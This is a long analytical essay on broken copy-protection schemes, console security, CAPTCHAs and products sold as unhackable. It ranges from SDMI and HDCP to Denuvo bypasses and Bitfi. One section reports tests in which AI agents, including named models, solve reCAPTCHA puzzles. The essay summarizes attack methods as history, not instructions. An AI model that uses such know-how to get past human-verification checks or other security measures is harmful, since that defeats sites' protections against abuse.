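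For each watermark, contestants received one song with and without the mark, and only the marked version of a second song. They had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound, and an automatic checker on SDMI's website reported whether they had succeeded. They had three weeks and were given neither a description of the technology nor the detection software.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox. The team could work out what each watermark added to a recording by comparing the marked and unmarked versions of the first song. It announced that it had defeated all four watermarks. SDMI disputed this because its checker had not judged sound quality. Competing for the prize money required signing a confidentiality agreement, so the team gave up the prize and wrote a paper.

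The watermarks that the team defeated within three weeks would probably have failed after release, because pirates would have had years to work and far more information, including a detector inside every player they bought. SDMI deserves credit for finding this out before anyone had built the technology into millions of players. It suspended its work in May 2001 without choosing a watermark.

The previous month, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America had written to Felten that publishing the paper could expose the team to legal action under the DMCA. The team withdrew it from a conference in April and then sued for the right to publish. The association said it had never intended to sue the team, which presented the paper in August. Threats like this make a lack of published breaks harder to interpret, because a researcher who finds a break may keep quiet.

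### Blu-ray and the ten-year forecast

By the time high-definition discs arrived in 2006, the industry had corrected most of the technical mistakes in CSS. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protected both Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD, used the AES cipher with 128-bit keys, and its designers published the specification. They expected some keys to leak, so each player had its own set, and the licensing body could make future discs unreadable to any player whose keys had leaked.

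In December 2006, less than a year after HD DVD went on sale, someone using the name muslix64 defeated its copy protection system, AACS. The cipher was sound, but muslix64 took keys from a software player. The same person broke Blu-ray the following month. Schneier wrote in *Blu-ray Cracked* that everyone would now find out whether the feature for recovering from such breaks worked.

Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) recounts that the licensing body blacklisted the leaked keys and that customers who got the new discs early confirmed the old keys had stopped working. Within days, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold disc-copying software, updated its product AnyDVD to copy the new discs. It had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until the blacklist came into force. The licensing body could blacklist that key too, but every disc already in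 the shops would remain copyable for months. An attacker who held back one key could therefore undo each repair much faster than the industry could make it.

Blu-ray had a second layer of copy protection called BD+. Each protected disc contained a small program that the player had to run. The program checked whether anyone had tampered with the player and repaired picture data that the studio had damaged on purpose. Audioholics, a home-theater website, reported that BD+ was first claimed to be "impenetrable" and later to be impenetrable for at least ten years. It quoted a 2007 forecast that BD+ "won't likely be breached for 10 years" and that any breach would affect only one film and one player.

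In the fall of 2007, SlySoft announced that it had broken BD+. BetaNews' *SlySoft's AnyDVD cracks BD+...again* (2008) calls this technically untrue, although copied films played under certain conditions. A few weeks later, the copy-protection company Macrovision agreed to buy BD+ for $45 million. On 19 March 2008, SlySoft released a version of AnyDVD that removed BD+ from discs. According to TechSpot, BD+ had been available since the summer of 2007, so it had lasted about nine months. SlySoft soon defeated a slightly changed version, and then a third version about a month after its release.

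Both parts of the forecast failed, but it came from an outside analyst, Richard Doherty, and did not suit the product well. According to TechSpot, BD+ was designed so that its owners could upgrade it once someone inevitably broke a version. A forecast of how long each upgrade would last, which was about a month judging by the third version, would have been more useful to a studio.

### The HDCP master key

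Intel's High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts a film on its way from the player to the screen, so that nobody can copy it by plugging in a recorder instead of a television. The player and the television must agree on a key even if they have never been connected before, and Intel's method for this made HDCP fragile.

The licensing body kept a secret master key M, a 40 × 40 grid of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. Each device has a public vector a of 40 zeros and ones, and a private vector of 40 numbers, Ma, which the licensing body calculated. When a player with vector a connects to a television with vector b, they exchange these public vectors. The player then computes b · (Ma) and the television computes a · (Mb). Because M is symmetric, both get the same number, which is their shared key.

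Every private number is a sum of entries in M, so someone who extracts the private numbers from enough devices can solve simultaneous equations for M. In 2001 Scott Crosby, Ian Goldberg and colleagues published this attack and calculated that about 40 devices would be enough. That summer the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said that he had also broken HDCP but would not publish his work, because he feared prosecution under the DMCA.

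Intel kept the design, and for nine years nobody publicly produced the key. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* reports that news of a master key on the internet came out on 14 September 2010, and that Intel confirmed on 16 September that it was real. Felten had explained years earlier that HDCP had a master key, but Techdirt's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key Is Out* reports that a supporter of copy protection who had written a book on the subject was still denying it that same week.

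Blacklisting could not repair this leak, because anyone with M can make valid keys for an unlimited number of new devices. According to TechSpot, an Intel spokesperson told CNET that the technology would remain effective because hundreds of licensees would keep using it and Intel could sue anyone who sold a device that exploited the leak. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, cites a better argument, that using the HDCP key would take custom hardware, whereas a free program had been enough to defeat CSS. In 2011 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum built such hardware for about €200, but by then few pirates needed it because they could already copy the discs directly.

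### Denuvo and the first weeks of sales

Many sellers of copy protection had lowered their claims by the time the Austrian company Denuvo entered the games business in 2014. When pirates cracked *Resident Evil 7* five days after its release in January 2017, Denuvo replied that it had always called its product hard to crack, never uncrackable. The trade site TechPowerUp wrote that Denuvo had only ever aimed for a "protection window". Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* says such products are meant to protect the first weeks of sales, when a heavily advertised game earns most of its money.

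Denuvo claims to delay cracks but doesn't say for how long, so no crack could strictly refute the claim. Publishers can still judge Denuvo by how long their games go uncracked and how much each extra week is worth.

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated the second figure in a study in *Entertainment Computing*. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* gives his sample as 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. He had no sales figures, so he used the number of user reviews and players instead. Pirates crack some games within days and others after months. He treated that timing as close to random so that he could compare games that had been cracked by a given week with similar ones that had not. The comparison would have been unfair if pirates had cracked the most popular games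 first, but heise online's *Games* reports that more expensive and better-reviewed games were not cracked any faster.

Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. 3DTested's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* puts the average loss after 12 weeks at zero. For a game that would have earned $100 million without a crack, protection that lasted six weeks instead of a few days would be worth about $15 million. News reports give different figures for the average loss across the cracked games, 15% in heise and 19% in Slashdot. The study measured only the revenue lost to cracks, and did not count sales lost because some players refuse to buy any game with Denuvo.

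Publishers behave much as one would expect from these figures. They pay for Denuvo by subscription and often remove it after a few months, according to McNally (2026) in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*.

Denuvo's effectiveness rose and fell during its first decade. Tom's Hardware reports that the first version lasted about a month and a later one about a year and a half, during which the main crackers almost gave up. In 2017 they were again cracking games on the day of release. From 2020 to 2025 most Denuvo games stayed uncracked, and the rest were usually cracked long after release. This may be partly because only two people, known as Empress and voices38, were apparently trying to crack Denuvo in those years. No game released with Denuvo in 2025 had a full crack until voices38 published one for *Doom: The Dark Ages*. Insider Gaming dates that crack to 13 March 2026, ten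 months after the game came out.

A full crack removes Denuvo's checks from the game, which can take an expert months. In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated an easier method, a bypass that leaves the game almost untouched. The bypass runs underneath Windows and returns false data when Denuvo checks the computer. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) reports that the wait for pirated copies fell from weeks to hours. Users first have to turn off important Windows security features, a risk that even pirates warned each other about.

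Within months, pirates had cracked or bypassed Denuvo's whole catalog, though PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* makes an exception for virtual-reality games. Flores, in *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games*, reported that the last 52 games on the pirates' list took about a month. At the end of March, Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised stronger versions, but in September Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours* still reported that the bypass worked on most Denuvo games.

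Full cracks of major 2026 releases usually came much later than the first playable pirated copies. Flores timed the first full crack of a 2026 game in *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked By Pirates*, and the gaming site DSOGaming followed later ones. Tom's Hardware's *Cracked version of Assassin’s Creed Black Flag Resynced leaked* (2026) covers games that pirates were playing before customers could, but gives conflicting dates for how much earlier.

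| Game (release in 2026) | First playable pirated copy | Full crack | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Resident Evil Requiem* (February) | About an hour after release | 41 days after release | Tom's Hardware, Flores |
| *Crimson Desert* (March) | Day of release | More than four months after | Tom's Hardware, DSOGaming |
| *Pragmata* (April) | Two days before release | About a month after | PCGamesN, Notebookcheck |
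| *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* (May) | Before release | Around release | Tom's Hardware, Notebookcheck |
| *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced* (July) | Before release | More than a month after | Tom's Hardware, DSOGaming |

Whether Denuvo still protects the sales window depends on whether a bypass counts as a crack. The full crack of *Resident Evil Requiem* came just before the six-week mark, when Volckmann estimates the loss at about 5%. If every pirate had been willing to use the bypass, the game would have had no protection after the first hour, and the loss could have been nearer 20%. The true figure depends on how many people will turn off their computer's defenses for a free game. Volckmann's data can't be used to estimate this because they end in 2022, before the bypass existed. The full crack of *LEGO Batman* is worse for Denuvo because it left no protected sales window,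 whether or not a bypass counts.

Like Intel, Denuvo went to court. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported that Denuvo sued voices38 in California in September 2026 over 26 games and asked for a ban on cracking any future ones. Denuvo did not know who voices38 was, and a court let it demand account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Sobiraj's *Denuvo versus voices38* (2026) says that Reddit refused and the other two had nothing useful, so in late November Denuvo asked for more time, until 15 March. The cracks continued, but the lawsuit may have had more effect on a group that made hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) says that the group reportedly shut down after a member raised the risk of legal action.

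### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot security for more than 12 years. Pirates were playing copied games on its predecessor, the Xbox 360, within about a year of its 2005 launch. In 2011, hackers found that a brief electrical pulse on the Xbox 360 processor's reset line could make the console skip a security check.

The designers of the Xbox One assumed that the attacker would be the console's owner, with physical access and unlimited time. They also assumed the owner could read or alter everything outside the main chip, including the disk and the flash memory. When the console starts, the chip first runs the boot ROM, a short program built into the silicon at the factory that nobody can change afterwards. The boot ROM checks that Microsoft has signed the next program before running it, and each program checks the next in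 the same way, up to the games. Another layer of software separates games from apps, so that a flaw in a video player, for example, does not expose the games. Tony Chen, a security engineer on the Xbox team, explained the work in a public talk in 2019 (Pure Xbox, 2026). The boot ROM went unbroken for six more years, so its security did not depend on keeping the general design secret.

In 2024 a hacker got unapproved software running in the apps part of the system, through a flaw that Microsoft could patch. The Xbox One's boot ROM held until March 2026, when the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss at the RE//verse security conference. He briefly collapsed the chip's supply voltage twice, at precise moments during start-up. Schneier (2026) explains in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that the first drop stopped the chip from setting up its memory protection and the second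 let Gaasedelen steer it to his own code. The Xbox 360 method no longer worked, and he had to build new tools to observe the console because so little of its activity was visible. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the search for the right timing at between 100,000 and several million restarts.

Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because it is in the silicon, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for wide use. It was mostly journalists who called the console "unhackable". According to the blogger mathewsachin (2026), Microsoft's engineers called it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", a relative claim that one break after 12 years does not refute. Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One by the end of 2020, so the boot security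 outlasted the whole time the company was selling it. That is far more protection than Denuvo has given any publisher.

Another explanation for the long record is that few people had a good reason to attack the Xbox One. Since 2016 Microsoft had let owners pay about $20 to switch an ordinary console into a developer mode and run their own software on it, so hobbyists could play old games through an emulator without breaking the console's security. Pirates also had little to gain, because Microsoft released most of its own later games for Windows too, where they were easier to copy.

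Sony's PlayStation 3 offers some support for this view. Owners could install Linux on the console from its launch in 2006, and it went more than three years without a serious public break. Sony removed the feature in April 2010. By the end of that year a group called fail0verflow had found a way to calculate the private key that Sony used to approve software, and the group argued that removing Linux had brought skilled people into the effort. But Sony removed Linux in response to an earlier attack, in which the American hacker George Hotz used it to get past part of the console's security in January 2010.

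Lack of interest does not fully explain why the Xbox One went unbroken for 12 years. TweakTown refers to numerous failed attempts over the years, and Gaasedelen's successful attack took far more work than the one on the Xbox 360. But Gaasedelen was a researcher with a conference talk to give, and by then a pirate could no longer have made much money from a break. Strong defenses and weak motives could each have produced the same record. Microsoft contributed to both, since it secured the console and also offered a developer mode that gave hobbyists what they would otherwise have broken in to get.

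## CAPTCHAs, 2000 to 2026

Few people had a good reason to attack the Xbox One, but spammers have always had a good reason to attack the sign-up pages of free email services. Around 2000, programs were opening thousands of Yahoo accounts a minute to send junk mail. Manuel Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon University designed a test for Yahoo that made each new user type a distorted word. The group called it a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart". A computer judges a CAPTCHA, whereas in Alan Turing's original 1950 test a human judge questions a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which.

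### A test built on an unsolved problem

In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues set out the theory in *CAPTCHA*. They defined a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass and current programs can't. They also required that writing a program that passed would mean solving a hard problem in AI, such as reading distorted text. They called this a win-win situation, because either websites could tell people from programs or somebody had made a useful advance. By contrast, a faster way to factor large numbers is useful mainly for breaking ciphers.

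"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" assumes, as Kerckhoffs did, that the attacker knows how the system works. Only the random choices behind each puzzle stay hidden, so a test that relies on a secret collection of photographs doesn't qualify as a CAPTCHA. Most companies that later sold or ran CAPTCHAs ignored this rule and kept their code secret.

The group acknowledged that nobody can prove that programs will always fail a test that people pass, because the human brain is in effect a program that passes it. The group counted a problem as hard if AI researchers agreed that it was, and many of those researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually. But a CAPTCHA has to work only when someone takes it. Unlike a new attack on a cipher, which can expose years of old messages, a new attack on a CAPTCHA doesn't affect past sign-ups, and the website can switch to another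 kind of puzzle.

RSA's users can respond to better attacks with longer keys, and the nearest equivalent for a CAPTCHA is to ask for more puzzles. Suppose people solve 90% of them and the best program solves 10%. A website that sets five puzzles and requires three correct answers will admit 99.1% of people and 0.9% of programs. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly as

1 / (β − η)²,

where β is the success rate of people and η that of programs. As programs catch up, people have to solve more and more puzzles. Once programs are ahead, extra puzzles help them.

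The formal claim concerned only the programs that existed at the time, so later breaks don't refute it. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004), a magazine article, made the stronger claim that adversaries could not obtain millions of free email accounts "unless they can solve an open problem in AI". This claim failed because an adversary can also pay people to solve the puzzles.

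### Distorted text

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a program that could read Yahoo's test before the theory was published. Their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, lists a New York Times article about the work from December 2002. The test, called EZ-Gimpy, showed one distorted word from a list of 561. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* reports that Mori and Malik used the public code to make 200 puzzles, adjusted their program on nine and tested it on the other 191. The program looked for outlines that resembled letters and kept only the strings that formed words on the list. It read 158 of the 191, or 83%. A second version, which compared whole words, read 92%. On Gimpy, a harder test that required three words from a jumble of about seven, it succeeded 33% of the time, which is enough for a spammer who can try again.

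This break fits the win-win argument. Mori and Malik used general object-recognition methods that also worked on handwritten digits and three-dimensional shapes. Von Ahn and his co-authors welcomed the result as progress in text recognition.

The CAPTCHA that Microsoft introduced on Hotmail in 2002 supports the argument much less well. Its designers wanted programs to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They knew that a program could already recognize a single distorted letter at least 95% of the time, so they tried to stop it from finding where each letter began and ended by scattering arcs that looked like parts of letters among the eight characters.

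In 2007 two researchers at Newcastle University separated the characters correctly in 92% of 500 puzzles that they had not used to develop the attack. It took about 80 milliseconds per puzzle on an ordinary desktop computer. Yan and El Ahmad, in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008), estimated the overall success rate by multiplying this by the chance of recognizing all eight characters:

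0.92 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.61.

The 61% success rate is an estimate, because the researchers did not run the recognition step, but it is about 6,000 times the designers' limit. The designers' claim that the puzzles were "extremely difficult and expensive for computers to solve" also failed. At Microsoft's request, the researchers kept the attack confidential until April 2008, seven months after reporting it.

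Their program cut the picture wherever a column contained no dark pixels, filled each connected shape with its own color and discarded shapes that were too small or too near the edge to be letters. These tricks worked because Microsoft drew its arcs in predictable ways, and they would help little with reading a street sign. Under the formal theory, reading one company's distortions is an AI problem, but solving it advances AI only if the solution also works on other problems.

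In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (2011), Stanford researchers Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell tested one tool on 15 text CAPTCHAs from popular websites, using 1,000 new puzzles from each. They thought the 0.01% goal too ambitious, since even random guesses sometimes succeed, and counted a scheme as broken if at least 1% of the tool's answers were right. By that standard, the tool broke 13 of the 15. Its success rate was 2% on the French social network Skyrock, 25% on Wikipedia, 43% on eBay and 93% on the file-sharing site Megaupload. With a 50% threshold, only five would have counted as broken. The right threshold depends on how many attempts a website allows before it blocks a visitor.

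The tool took at least a year to write, but using it to break the last three schemes took less than three hours and required no new algorithm. The puzzles that websites had designed separately were therefore less independent than they looked. The two schemes the tool did not break were Google's own, then more than four years old, and reCAPTCHA, which Google had bought in 2009.

Other companies animated the letters. NuCaptcha advertised its videos as "the most secure and usable captcha", but in 2012 researchers showed that a program could read most of them. The same researchers proposed a replacement that they believed was secure, in which letters are visible only through their motion. A later team read up to 89% of its moving codewords. Like the inventors of machine-learning defenses whom Tramèr and colleagues studied, the 2012 researchers had overestimated their own design, even though they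 were good at breaking others.

Google ended the era of distorted-text CAPTCHAs by breaking its own product, reCAPTCHA. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network trained to read house numbers in street photographs, which also solved 99.8% of the hardest reCAPTCHA text puzzles. This is the clearest case of the win-win that the Carnegie Mellon group had hoped for, although breaking the CAPTCHA was a by-product of work on the useful problem.

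### The checkbox and the traffic lights

A year later Google announced a replacement, the "No CAPTCHA reCAPTCHA", now known as reCAPTCHA v2. Visitors tick a box marked "I'm not a robot" while Google's software analyzes their behavior and information about their browser. They get a picture puzzle, such as finding all the squares with traffic lights, only if that analysis is inconclusive. Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, admitted that distorted text alone was "no longer a dependable test". He said the new system would let many people verify "securely and easily" that they were human, but gave no figure for how often programs would get through. His figures were about convenience, such as the more than 60% of WordPress's reCAPTCHA traffic that had received the new version in the previous week.

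By 2016 researchers could automatically solve about 70% of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (Hossen and Hei, 2021) describes an attack on reCAPTCHA's main rival that solved 96% of 270 puzzles from live websites, taking about 19 seconds each.

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, further trained a free image-recognition model on about 14,000 labeled pictures. The model identified only 82% of single pictures correctly, but in one trial it got past reCAPTCHA in all 100 sessions, because a visitor who makes a mistake gets another puzzle. The 100% is a share of sessions, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 70%. In the best set-up, the program needed an average of 2.7 puzzles per session. A human tester needed 3.5, but the difference could be chance, and only one person was tested, on Google's demonstration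 page.

Two other results from the same experiments suggest that the puzzles were never the main defense. Adding a real user's cookies and browsing history to the program's browser cut the average number of puzzles from 8.4 to 2.7. When every session came from a single internet address, reCAPTCHA began setting one puzzle after another on the 21st session, and the researchers gave up at about 200. Google's monitoring could still stop a careless attacker even when its pictures were no longer hard for programs.

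### People against programs

For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 paid participants solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds used on popular websites, and compared the results with those of the best published attacks.

| Type | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
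| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | Not available | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose rotation and selection games | 18–42 | Not available | Not available | Not available |

Programs were more accurate than people wherever both figures exist. The comparison is rough because the attacks come from different papers and years. The human accuracy figure for distorted text is also too low. It measures how often participants agreed with each other, and average agreement rises from 65% to 85% when capitalization is ignored.

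Even so, people fail CAPTCHAs often enough that a website that turns away everyone who gets one wrong will lose real customers. Others leave without trying. In a follow-up study, 30% of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, even though they were being paid. Those asked to create accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who knew they had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs.

### General AI agents and what replaces the puzzles

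Attackers once had to build a program for each kind of puzzle, but a general AI agent can look at an unfamiliar web page, work out what to do and click. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 kinds of puzzle, including sliders, counting tasks and pictures to click in order. In May 2025, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles and the best agent solved 40%.

Later that year Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, tried three leading models on reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. The models did worst when new pictures appeared after each click and when one object stretched across several squares. They are now more than a year old, and current models are much better at using a computer, so these figures are a poor guide to what stops agents today. In September *Robot Visions* (2026) reported breaking reCAPTCHA "at Zero Cost and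 Zero Shot", where "zero shot" means without training a model on its puzzles.

An agent may also stop at a CAPTCHA because its maker designed it to. When OpenAI released its browsing agent Operator in January 2025, it handed CAPTCHAs to the user. A website owner who sees agents stop at a CAPTCHA therefore learns little about whether a spammer's agent would stop.

Many websites now rely less on puzzles. With reCAPTCHA v3, the visitor sees no test. Google scores how the visitor uses the site, and the website decides what to do with low scores. But someone with a new computer or strict privacy settings can look suspicious, and Plesner and colleagues note that many websites give such visitors the older v2 picture puzzles.

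Device attestation checks hardware instead of testing intelligence. Apple's version, introduced in 2022, gives a website cryptographic confirmation that a request comes from a genuine Apple device, without revealing whose it is. This makes large attacks more expensive, because the attacker needs real devices, but it can't show that a person is using the device. An agent running on its owner's laptop has a genuine device and a real browsing history. Some websites want to admit such agents, and in 2025 Cloudflare began recognizing ones that identify themselves with a cryptographic signature.

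### Whether a broken test is worth using

Long before capable agents existed, spammers could get past CAPTCHAs by paying services in low-wage countries to solve them by hand. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko et al., 2010) found prices as low as $1 per thousand. Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs would not prevent mass sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day.

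The price of solving CAPTCHAs has changed little. In the mid-2020s, solving services typically advertised reCAPTCHA v2 solutions at about $1 to $3 per thousand. Software now does much of the solving. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) inferred from response times and prices that one service, CapSolver, was fully automated. CapSolver still succeeded more than 80% of the time against most CAPTCHAs.

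Motoyama and colleagues nevertheless defended CAPTCHAs. They argued, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), that a CAPTCHA "adds friction to the attacker's business model" and so spares the website from using costlier defenses on everyone. On this view, a CAPTCHA works by raising attackers' costs. Vendors leave out the amount, which is a tenth of a cent per attempt, or perhaps three tenths, based on prices in the solving market.

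Whether the cost of solving CAPTCHAs deters an attacker depends on how much the attacker earns. A spammer who expects to make $500 from a million forum comments would not pay $1,000 to solve a million CAPTCHAs, but one who expects $5,000 would. For a ticket tout who makes $50 on each seat, the cost is negligible.

CAPTCHAs also take up users' time. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people at a university, estimated that the world had spent 819 million hours on 512 billion reCAPTCHA v2 sessions, worth at least $6.1 billion in wages. The total is unreliable because it assumes 100 million users a day from 2010, four years before v2 existed. The average of 5.8 seconds per session is more useful, and is plausible if most people only tick the box. At the same wage rate, that much of an honest visitor's time is worth about 1.2 cents, or between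 4 and 12 times what an attacker pays to get past the same test. For a picture puzzle that takes 15 to 26 seconds, the visitor's time is worth between 3 and 5 cents.

The same study concludes that reCAPTCHA v2 has "an immense cost and no security". The claim of "no security" goes too far, because it rests on evidence that programs can pass the test, which doesn't show how many spammers never tried because it was too expensive. Those spammers are hard to count, but a website could estimate their number by switching the test off on a random share of its pages and comparing the abuse there with the abuse on the rest.

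Showing a CAPTCHA to everyone is hard to justify at these prices unless the abuse is enormous in volume and worth almost nothing per attempt. The case is better for showing it only to visitors who already look suspicious, because flagged attackers still pay the same tenth of a cent and most honest visitors don't have to solve one.

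## Products sold as unbreakable, and the law on such claims, 2001 to 2026

Larry Ellison unveiled Oracle's "Unbreakable" slogan at Comdex, a computer trade fair, in November 2001, and the first published flaw followed in December. David Litchfield, a British security researcher, had found a programming mistake in Oracle's application server, which connects websites to databases, that could let an outsider take control of the machine over the internet. By mid-January 2002, according to The Register, Oracle was preparing fixes for at least seven more flaws he had found, and one of the more serious had been in every version of the database since at least 1999.

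In *Hackproofing Oracle Application Server*, Litchfield (2002) contradicted Ellison by name and wrote that "Oracle 9 is breakable". He showed how an attacker could take over an Oracle website and then the database behind it, so neither "Can't break it" nor "Can't break in" held up. Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Flaws Found in Oracle DB, App Server* (2002) reported that the campaign was still running when he released a series of advisories in February.

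Litchfield did not think Oracle was unusually careless. He knew of nobody exploiting the holes, and he said Oracle was far ahead of its competitors in independent security evaluations. He thought a couple of months was quick for fixing software that ran on about sixty operating systems.

Mary Ann Davidson, Oracle's security chief, argued that the "Unbreakable" slogan would improve security by "forcing us to live up to the statement". Four years later, Litchfield publicly demonstrated another serious flaw because Oracle had not fixed it in the three months since he reported it. *Researcher Bares Oracle Zero-Day Flaw at Black Hat* (Naraine, 2006) called this a rare departure from the policy of Litchfield's firm, which was to keep such details private. One slow repair is weak evidence about a company of Oracle's size, but it is not what we would expect if Davidson was right. Oracle kept using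 the word anyway. It launched a support service called Unbreakable Linux later in 2006, and later named its version of the Linux kernel the Unbreakable Enterprise Kernel.

### Windows 10 S

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, spread through hospitals and businesses around the world. A month later, in Microsoft's *Windows 10 Creators Update provides next-gen ransomware protection*, the manager Robert Lefferts wrote, "No known ransomware works against Windows 10 S". Windows 10 S, a new version of Windows, ran only apps from Microsoft's store and blocked many of the tools that attackers rely on.

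The word "known" makes Microsoft's claim closer to a report that no working ransomware had been found than to the absolute guarantee it sounds like, and there was little evidence behind it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft claims no known ransomware will work against Windows 10 S* dates the post to 8 June. The first laptop designed for the system came out the following week, so criminals had had almost no reason to write ransomware for it.

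Microsoft said that "no known ransomware" runs on Windows 10 S. ZDNet reporters got a laptop running the system on its first day and asked Matthew Hickey, co-founder of the security firm Hacker House, whether ransomware would install on it. ZDNet's *Microsoft says 'no known ransomware' runs on Windows 10 S* describes how he gained full control in a little over three hours, starting from a malicious Word document and using only publicly known techniques. He did not install ransomware because it might have spread to other devices on the network. Microsoft replied that, based on the information from ZDNet, its statement "holds true".

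Microsoft's claim held only as narrowly worded, and it came close to failing outright. Hickey said he could have run Locky, a well-known ransomware program, on the laptop. If he had, most people would have concluded that known ransomware worked on Windows 10 S, though Microsoft could have answered that he had first taken over the machine by hand.

### The Bitfi wallet

Bitfi sold a $120 device for holding cryptocurrency. Anyone with the private key to a cryptocurrency account can spend its coins, and most devices of this kind store the key in a protected chip. Bitfi's device instead calculated the key each time the owner typed a passphrase, and was supposed to discard the key within milliseconds. In July 2018 the antivirus pioneer John McAfee called it the "world's first unhackable device" and announced a $100,000 prize for hacking it, as Reisinger (2018) reported in *John McAfee Will Give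 You $100K If You Crack His ‘Unhackable’ Crypto-Wallet*. The company later raised the prize to $250,000.

Bitfi's terms for the prize, which the security blog rya.nc reproduces, made the equally sweeping claim that "our security is absolute". To win, a contestant had to buy a device loaded with a few dollars' worth of coins and extract them without knowing the passphrase. If the device stored no key, it held nothing to extract. The terms did not cover a thief who tampers with a wallet, returns it and waits for the owner to type the passphrase. Bitfi said elsewhere that such tampering was impossible, and Munro (2018) set out to test that claim in *Hacking the Bitfi. Part 1*.

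Researchers took about a week to break into the Bitfi cryptocurrency wallet, which was sold as unhackable. The Register's *'Unhackable' Bitfi crypto-currency wallet maker will be shocked to find fingernails exist* (2018) reported that the device was a cheap Android phone with parts removed, and that anyone could take off the back with their fingernails and alter what was inside. The Next Web's *John McAfee’s ‘unhackable’ Bitcoin wallet (allegedly) got hacked* (2018) reported that by 2 August a Dutch researcher had full control of a wallet and had changed its software. McAfee replied that gaining control was not a hack, because "The wallet is hacked when someone gets the coins". Security Affairs reported that Bitfi did not pay its bounty because it considered the attack outside the terms.

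On 30 August Saleem Rashid, who was 15, showed that his team could read the keys from a wallet's memory. Tom's Hardware's *John McAfee’s Crypto Wallet Keeps Getting Hacked* explains that the keys stayed there longer than Bitfi had said. This met the substance of McAfee's own test, since a thief needs only the keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bitfi Retracts ‘Unhackable’ Claims* reports that Bitfi announced it had hired a security manager, closed the bounties and dropped the word "unhackable", but that McAfee kept using the word and offered a new $20 million challenge.

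Bitfi's claim failed, and withdrawing it did not help people who had already bought a wallet. Eleven months later, one of the researchers, Cybergibbons, complained in *Bitfi* that the company had still not told customers about the two main attacks. A Bitfi representative had said that an attack took at least ten minutes and worked 25% to 30% of the time. The researchers said it took two minutes and that they had never seen it fail. When Bitfi said in 2019 that it had fixed the memory problem, it gave outsiders no way to check.

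### Apple's narrower claims

Apple has made much more careful claims about two recent protections. The first, Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, turns off features that attackers have used to get into phones, including most kinds of message attachment and some web technologies. Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, quotes Apple's description of it as an "extreme, optional protection" for people who may face a sophisticated attack aimed at them personally. When it launched, Fortune (2022) quoted a Toronto spyware expert who predicted that it would raise costs for spyware firms but did not suggest that it would stop them.

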